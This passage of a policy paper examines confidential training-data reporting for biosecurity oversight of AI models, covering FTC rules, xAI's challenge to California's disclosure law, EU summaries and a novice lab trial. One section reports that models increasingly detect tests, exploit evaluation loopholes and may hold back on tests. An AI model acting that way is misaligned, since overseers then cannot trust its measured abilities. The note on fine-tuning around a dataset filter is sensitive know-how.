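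These rules have several gaps. The most obvious is that documents can still leak, as the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI did. That leak revealed the agency's questions but not OpenAI's answers, which would have been far more useful to a rival.

The FTC can also share confidential material with federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it secret and use it only for law enforcement. This means more people read a company's report, but the sharing may still be too limited for a biosecurity programme. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the health agencies' virologists are not law enforcement, so the FTC probably could not send them a developer's task list under this provision. The FTC could hire outside biologists as consultants, but a standing disclosure duty that relied on other agencies' expertise would need its own sharing rule.

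Confidential material can also become public through Congress. Section 21 does not let the FTC withhold it from either house or its committees, though the agency must tell the company about the request. Members of Congress have constitutional immunity for what they say in congressional proceedings, so a senator could read a task list aloud in a hearing and the developer could do little about it.

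If the FTC took a developer to court, the training record might be central evidence. The judge would decide whether to seal it or limit who reads it, and judges dislike deciding cases on secret evidence. The confidentiality rules bind only the agency, so they don't protect the developer's own copy of the report. An author suing for copyright infringement could ask the developer for that copy, and its list of sources would save the author's lawyers months of work. Congress could bar private plaintiffs from using the reports, much as it keeps the findings of federal air-crash investigators out of damages suits. Developers would probably value that more than another promise of secrecy from the FTC.

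### When the list itself is dangerous

A company with strong reasons to protect its trade secrets may have no reason to protect hazardous information. Suppose a university laboratory trains a biological model entirely on public archives and does not mind who reads its report. The report gives the number of laboratory measurements for each family of viruses and identifies the collections that improved the model most. Although every collection is already public, the list would save an attacker the work of identifying the most useful ones. The exemption for confidential commercial information would probably not apply, because the laboratory does not treat the list as confidential.

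A list of what a developer removed could be just as sensitive. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which some of them further trained the DNA model Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, which its developers had left out of the original training data. The model became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen. Someone trying to undo a filter has to know what is missing, and a precise filtering report would contain that information.

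The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a Puget Sound area resident requested maps and data about explosives stored at a local naval base, and the Navy refused because it feared for the base's security. The Supreme Court held that the exemption the Navy relied on covered only personnel matters. It noted that the government could classify sensitive information or ask Congress for a new exemption.

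Classifying training reports would limit them to people with security clearances, which many of the biologists best able to understand them do not have. Exempting specific information from public disclosure would be less restrictive. Congress created such an exemption in 2002, when it barred federal agencies from releasing registration records that show which laboratories hold which dangerous pathogens and toxins, and where. A training-data law could likewise bar agencies from releasing the biological sections of the reports, whether or not the developer wanted them kept secret.

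An exemption does not protect records from theft, however. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A single government file describing the most sensitive biological data behind every leading model would be a more attractive target than any one company's records. This is a good reason for the government never to hold the detailed index.

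### Deciding who sees what

Separating government from other recipients, as Kolt and colleagues do, is one way to limit exposure. The Frontier Model Forum has a finer, three-tier scheme for the results of biological safety tests. The first tier is public and includes the research question, general methods and main findings. The second adds detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The third is private and includes training data and exploitable weaknesses in a particular model.

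The forum gives three reasons for putting training data in the third tier: the risk of misuse, commercial sensitivity, and attention hazards, meaning that publishing something can draw the wrong people's interest to it. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have a commercial interest in the same placement that the safety reasons support. The tiers are also hard to apply to a training report, because the forum puts general details of fine-tuning in the second tier and the data in the third, and an entry such as "20,000 worked examples of failed experiments" could belong in either.

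Two of the forum's other points would also work well here. It allows developers to say publicly that they excluded a type of data, such as virology, so customers can hold them to that statement without seeing the details. It also notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks an ability. By the same logic, a developer that answers "None" should have to show an auditor more evidence than a developer that declares millions of attempts.

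Officials could read the detailed records in a secure room instead of taking copies. The government already has a similar system for chemical plants. In 1999 Congress restricted access to the plants' worst-case accident scenarios, which many people feared would end up on the internet. Members of the public can read paper copies in federal reading rooms, for up to ten plants a month, and can take notes but not photocopies. The court order that let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data also required a secured computer without internet access. xAI cites that order as proof that courts treat such data as secret. The order also shows that outsiders can examine the data without making it public.

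Bloomfield and colleagues propose that scientists work with sensitive pathogen data in a stricter kind of room, called a trusted research environment. Approved users send their code to the data, and only checked results may leave. English health researchers already work with patient records this way. A regulator could similarly query a developer's full index, for example to count the records in each restricted tier, and take away only the totals. If the developer ran the room, it would see every query and could learn what the officials suspected, so an independent host would be better. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest hiding unique marks in sensitive datasets to trace leaks. An agency could mark each recipient's copy of a report in the same way.

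Published totals can reveal confidential figures. If the FTC published the combined number of restricted records that two developers had used, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Similarly, if one developer's total rose from 40,000 to 43,000 records in the quarter when it licensed a laboratory's data, a reader could guess that the dataset held about 3,000 records. Reporting the total as "10,000 to 100,000" in both quarters would prevent this, and an official who only needs to decide which models to test would lose little useful detail.

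If the report aggregated too much, regulators couldn't tell which models to examine. Under a 1984 law, cigarette makers could give the health department a list of the ingredients they added to tobacco without identifying the company or brand that used each one. An official reading an equivalent list for AI would learn that some developer had trained a model on virology experiments, but not which developer. A workable compromise would be for each developer to give the agency approximate counts for each named model and keep the index itself, filing a hash of the index in advance.

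### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI's suit is the main test so far of whether a government can make developers describe their training data at all. California requires a summary on the developer's own website, covering 12 topics. xAI sued in December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day, which it said gave away no secrets. It argued that anything fuller would take its property without compensation and force it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow.

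On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, though he accepted that xAI could sue because it faced a credible threat of enforcement. xAI had argued that the law was vague because it could not tell whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal thought the list of topics made the duty clear enough, and he observed that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A federal law that asked only for a "sufficiently detailed" summary would be easier to challenge as vague, at least until the FTC wrote the form.

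xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. Even if xAI loses this appeal, it can go on to argue the full case with more evidence.

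### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Bernal did not reject the idea that datasets might qualify, but according to PPC Land, he objected that xAI had written about the industry in general. The company conceded that many companies' datasets overlap and never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large or well cleaned. A developer that showed a judge its actual data under seal might do better.

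The argument is much weaker when the report goes to a regulator. xAI complains that rivals would read its secrets, and it criticises California for giving companies no way to mark information confidential. If a regulator keeps the report secret, the developer keeps its advantage. xAI also relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule letting union organisers onto farms was a taking. But the Court also said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally would not be takings.

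In *Monsanto*, pesticide makers had to give the government their safety research before they could sell a product. The Court held that publishing research submitted while the law promised secrecy could be a taking, but that Monsanto had no such claim over research it submitted after the law changed, because it knew the new terms. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of a takings claim by applying a reporting duty only to models whose training starts after the law passes. A developer would respond by citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers because selling raisins is not a special privilege that the government grants. It is an open question whether courts would treat frontier models like pesticides or like raisins. The usual remedy against the federal government is a later claim for money, so this argument would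 rarely block a reporting requirement.

The closest recent case concerns an Oregon law that makes drug companies report prices and costs to the state, which can publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. A trial judge held that publishing them would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, over a partial dissent, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Judge Koh, 2025). Inverse Condemnation, a property-law blog, points out that Oregon had not published any trade secrets. AI developers could still argue that their situation is different. In their petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026), the drug makers ask whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lose the right to expect secrecy, and few people would put AI in that category yet.

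### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because the disclosures it requires help customers choose a model. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test, but not a likelihood.

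A confidential report does not inform customers, so the government could not defend it on that ground. It could rely instead on *Stolfi*. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* explains that, under *Stolfi*, a duty to report to the government faces the strictest test only if it makes a company express a political or ideological view. Reporting the number of protein structures in a training set would not do that. But xAI (2026) has told the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle, and courts outside that circuit do not have to follow it.

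The subject of the questions still matters. In 2024, as Lawfare recounts, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories the state had chosen. An FTC form asking how much "misinformation" was in a training set would face the same legal problem.

Courts may also strike down a badly designed disclosure duty even if the reports are confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their largest donors to the state in confidence. California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of these lists online, and it hardly ever used them to start an investigation. The case was about donors' freedom of association, which a protein dataset does not involve. But an agency that collected training reports, leaked some and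 read few of them would struggle to convince a judge that it needed them.

### Unreasonable search

xAI did not claim that California had searched it, which makes sense because AB 2013 sends no official to look at anyone's records. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches becomes relevant only when the government is the recipient, so moving from publication to confidential reporting makes this objection stronger.

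A single FTC demand would usually survive a Fourth Amendment challenge under *Morton Salt*, provided the questions are clear and relevant. A standing duty to report is less certain to survive. The Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). But in 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data about their hosts every month, because the city was demanding so much without any particular suspicion. A page of task counts looks more like the banks' reports, while a quarterly copy of the full document index would look more like the Airbnb data.

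Surprise audits could also be challenged in court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested before any neutral person had considered the objection. The Court allows looser rules for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but declined to treat hotels as one of them. AI developers would expect the same treatment as hotels. An agency could meet this objection by giving developers a few days to challenge an inspection order before a judge, while requiring them to preserve their logs.

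## Judging the results: what disclosure adds to oversight and where it stops

California and the European Union already require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. These descriptions are the best available evidence of how a federal requirement might turn out, although legislators did not write either requirement with biological weapons in mind.

### What California got

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a developer's "high-level summary" of its datasets to cover, among other things, their sources or owners, the amount and types of data in them, when the developer collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston complains that the law requires developers to disclose when they first used each dataset but not whether any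 of them contains information about biological weapons.

Shen and colleagues trace how the bill became so general. Its supporters argued in 2024 that Californians could not choose sensibly between AI products without knowing what data went into them. Industry groups replied that key terms were vague and that the bill did too little to protect trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the data's size in broad ranges.

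The companies' answers are just as general. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's document is longer, and Johnston checked it against the law item by item. It gives the size of the company's datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. It refers readers to each model's system card for the dates of collection, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He doubts that the document meets even the law's minimum requirements, a question no court has yet decided.

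None of these documents would reveal that a model had been trained on a biochemical task. A developer could hire chemists to write 50,000 worked examples of the task and truthfully describe them as text from human experts.

Developers also risk little by disclosing vaguely. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect any case the government brings to rely on California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

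### What Europe got

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, the same phrase as in Beyer's bill. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". Developers tick a size range for each kind of media, name large public datasets, describe the websites they copied, and identify the models that generated their synthetic data.

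The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. In the meantime, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google offered only very brief descriptions in the documents accompanying their models. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find no summary from any leading developer. They found five from other developers, mostly open-source teams, and gave four of the five passing grades, so the form was evidently not too hard to complete.

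That finding is now out of date. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that tracks and grades the summaries, listed 80, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The lab also listed 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since the lab says that finding them is the hardest part of its work.

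The timing suggests that the prospect of fines influenced the large companies more than the duty itself did. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one that carries a fine for not answering. The Commission has not named the companies. It was still reviewing their replies on 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

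Enforcement has so far produced more summaries, but not very informative ones. AI Accountability Lab gives separate grades for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+, and GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a D+ summary. It is seven pages long, gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, and names one dataset, the public web archive Common Crawl. The form asks for the most relevant websites, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", a category broad enough to include both a virology archive and a mathematics archive.

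Two other answers come closer to what a biosecurity official would want to know. OpenAI says that specialised models wrote examples for "targeted training objectives" in subjects where data is scarce, and that experienced professionals created data representing real work. A reader can't tell from this whether either kind of data includes diagnosing failed experiments. OpenAI also says that its account of the types and quantities of data covers all later releases of the model, so the account might stay the same even after months of extra chemistry training.

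The summary does give one useful lead by naming GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. An official with detailed records for those three models would know to check them next.

The European form is mainly for people who want to know whether a company used their work, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for omitting protein design. But if the FTC had to interpret "sufficiently detailed" under Beyer's bill and copied the European form, it would probably get the same answers.

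### Whether companies are becoming more open anyway

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that developers are volunteering less information, so a new law would matter more. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them, on a 100-point scale, on how much they make public about building, testing and distributing their main model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. Companies could dispute or clarify the findings before the scores became final.

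The companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Training data, computing power and the effects of models after release were among the subjects companies revealed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Part of the fall in scores may come from changes in measurement, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had never scored before, including xAI and DeepSeek. However, Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies stopped publishing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power used for its model in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

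Twenty of the indicators concern training data. They cover details such as the five main sources of each kind of data and the mix of subjects, so even a company with a high score might not reveal how often its model was trained on a laboratory task. The index also measures only public information, so it can't show what the same companies would tell a regulator in confidence, though it suggests they are unlikely to volunteer that information soon.

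### Why disclosure laws disappoint

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training data tend to fail in three ways. (Two of the writers also worked on the transparency index, so the criticisms are not entirely independent.)

A disclosure law can fail at the drafting stage if it requires information that cannot serve the law's purpose, a problem Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. They distinguish written descriptions of the data from access to it, which might mean searching for one document, seeing a sample or holding the whole dataset, and they identify the minimum each purpose requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs someone to search the data for it, but under AB 2013 she gets a statement such as Google's, that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material.

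Even the right information about training data may not show whether a model is fair. A dataset with few examples from a minority group can still produce a fair model if the developer gives those examples extra weight in training. Shen and colleagues conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model.

Supporters of confidential, task-level reports have a good answer to the drafting problem. Shen and colleagues do not consider biosecurity, where an official choosing which models to test doesn't need to search for a particular document. A written description is enough if it gives the amount of practice on each task. But supporters should concede the point about fair models, which applies equally to biology. Exposure to a task is not the same as ability at it, and no report can certify that a model is safe.

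A well-drafted law can still fail if nobody enforces it. This is the enforcement gap. Shen and colleagues want legislators to name one responsible agency, fund it adequately and scale penalties to the violation. AB 2013 does none of this, and it gives companies a reason to disclose as little as possible. An honest list of sources could help copyright owners sue, and a $2,500 penalty for vagueness is trivial next to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one such case.

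Confidentiality removes some of this incentive, especially if Congress stops private plaintiffs from using the reports, but it does not make false reports easier to detect. Audits work much better on practice problems than on pre-training text, so the supporter's answer applies to only part of the report.

The impact gap occurs when companies disclose accurately but nothing changes. Consumer disclosure works only if people understand the information, have something better to switch to, and switch in large enough numbers for companies to notice. Shen and colleagues doubt that any of these conditions hold for AI. American home buyers already face 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans, and these have not stopped predatory lending. And if every good model was trained on most of the internet, customers who dislike that have no good alternative.

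This criticism barely applies to a report made to a regulator, which can hire specialists to read it and does not depend on shoppers to act. But an agency with no power to act on a worrying report is in much the same position as the home buyer.

Nobody outside government could interpret or grade a confidential report. Shen and colleagues want journalists, academics and charities to interpret disclosures for everyone else, and AI Accountability Lab could grade the European summaries only because they were public. An agency could allow a little outside scrutiny by publishing which companies had filed, how complete each report was, and how many tests the reports had prompted.

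### What a human trial can measure

Opponents of disclosure can fairly ask why a regulator should study the training data when it could test the finished model. Tests have the better record so far. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. No public summary of training data is known to have had a comparable effect.

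Most of these tests measure what a model can write. The best way to find out whether its answers help someone at a laboratory bench is to watch people try. A randomised trial published in 2026 did this with 153 novices, some of whom used mid-2025 language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one person's outcome could have changed the result. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of working without the models to 7 in favour of working with them. The trial is therefore no evidence that the models helped novices finish, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required about 320 people in each group.

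The result still shows something that no training report could. A report might show that a model had learned from every published laboratory manual, and a written test might show that it could recite them. Unlike either, a trial includes human mistakes, such as asking the wrong question, misreading a correct answer or contaminating a sample without noticing. Here, those mistakes seem to have been enough to stop almost everyone in both groups.

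Trials are slow, however, and developers have since replaced the models tested in this one with much more capable ones. The participants were also novices, so the results do not show whether a model would help a trained virologist with something new, which is the kind of danger that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes. A regulator could not run a trial for every release and would need a way to choose which models and tasks to test.

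### What only the data can show

Training records can help with that choice, and they can also show whether a test score reflects a model's ability. A model might answer 400 of 500 biology questions correctly, a score of 80%, but its training records might show that it was trained on 200 of those exact questions. If it got all of those right, it answered only 200 of the other 300 correctly, or 67%. The lower figure is the better guide to how it would handle a new problem. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests, so outsiders cannot make this correction.

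A test can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A training log doesn't change with the model's behaviour. If a developer's report shows six million attempts at diagnosing failed experiments, and the model then does badly on a test of that skill, an official should want to know why. The training may not have worked, the test may be poor, or the model may have held back.

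Training data also exists before there is a finished model to test, and the developer already knows which practice tasks it has bought or built. If those include a large set of protein design problems, an agency that hears about them in March can find specialists and prepare a test before the model is ready in June.

An agency that could have either the training-data report or the tests, but not both, should choose the tests, because a capable general model can be good at a task it never practised. The strongest case for collecting training data is that it would help the agency decide what to test and interpret the results.

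### What a regulator could do with a report

Some uses of a report need only the report. Others depend on powers that a disclosure law would not provide by itself.

| Use | What the report contributes | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing models to examine** | Amount of practice at each task | Specialists to read it |
| **Ordering a test** | A reason to test one ability and not another | Authority to run the test or make the developer run it |
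| **Questioning a safety claim** | Figures to compare with the claim | Power to compel further answers, and a legal standard for misleading claims |
| **Tracing a dataset** | Names, versions and parent models | Reports from every relevant developer, in the same format |
| **Requiring a fix or delaying a release** | Supporting evidence | Authority over the model itself |

The gap in American oversight is most obvious in ordering tests. The FTC can demand the results of tests a company has already run, but its information-gathering powers probably do not let it require new ones. The Commerce Department's testing centre has the skills to run tests but relies largely on voluntary agreements. A developer that had trained a model heavily on laboratory troubleshooting could report this honestly and then decline to let anyone examine the model.

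Disclosure would make it easier to question a developer's safety claims. The FTC can already investigate deception, and a report listing 40,000 laboratory measurements of human viruses would plainly conflict with a claim to have removed virology data.

Many safety claims are harder to disprove with a number. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena thinks access to company documents is necessary but will not expose such choices, and proposes a public classification that would make them visible without telling companies how to choose. A training report could apply this idea with little extra work by having the developer name, next to each heavily practised task, the test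 that covers it or explain why it ran none.

Tracing a dataset needs the least extra authority but the most cooperation. If scientists found that a set of viral measurements was more hazardous than they had thought, an official could search the reports for its name and version and find every model trained on it, directly or through another model's outputs. If one model's report were missing, the official could not trace the data through that model to others trained on its outputs. The European summaries are not detailed enough for such a search, because a developer can describe its private datasets in a single general sentence, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra.

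Finding the affected models would not fix them. The FTC's past deletion orders offer little help with a dataset that a developer downloaded lawfully. If the developer had released the model's weights, a deletion order would not reach the copies on other people's computers.

The EU has given more of these powers to a single body, the European Commission's AI Office. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of the most advanced models must also address chemical and biological risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).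 So the office could, in principle, ask a developer in confidence which biochemical tasks it had used and then test the model on them.

There is no public sign that it has. Mondaq describes the August safety questions as covering the protection of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, while the questions about training data concerned copyright. The Commission is already considering stronger copyright duties. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) says that the Commission, in its latest consultation, acknowledges problems in putting the summaries into practice and raises the possibility of record-keeping rules and independent audits. Records that traced copyrighted books through training could also trace virology papers if the rules covered both.

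An American agency could find out whether its programme worked by testing some models that the reports had flagged and others picked at random, then comparing how often each group had a worrying ability. If the true rates were 23% and 10%, as in the earlier invented example, the agency would need about 125 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and testing that many would probably take years.
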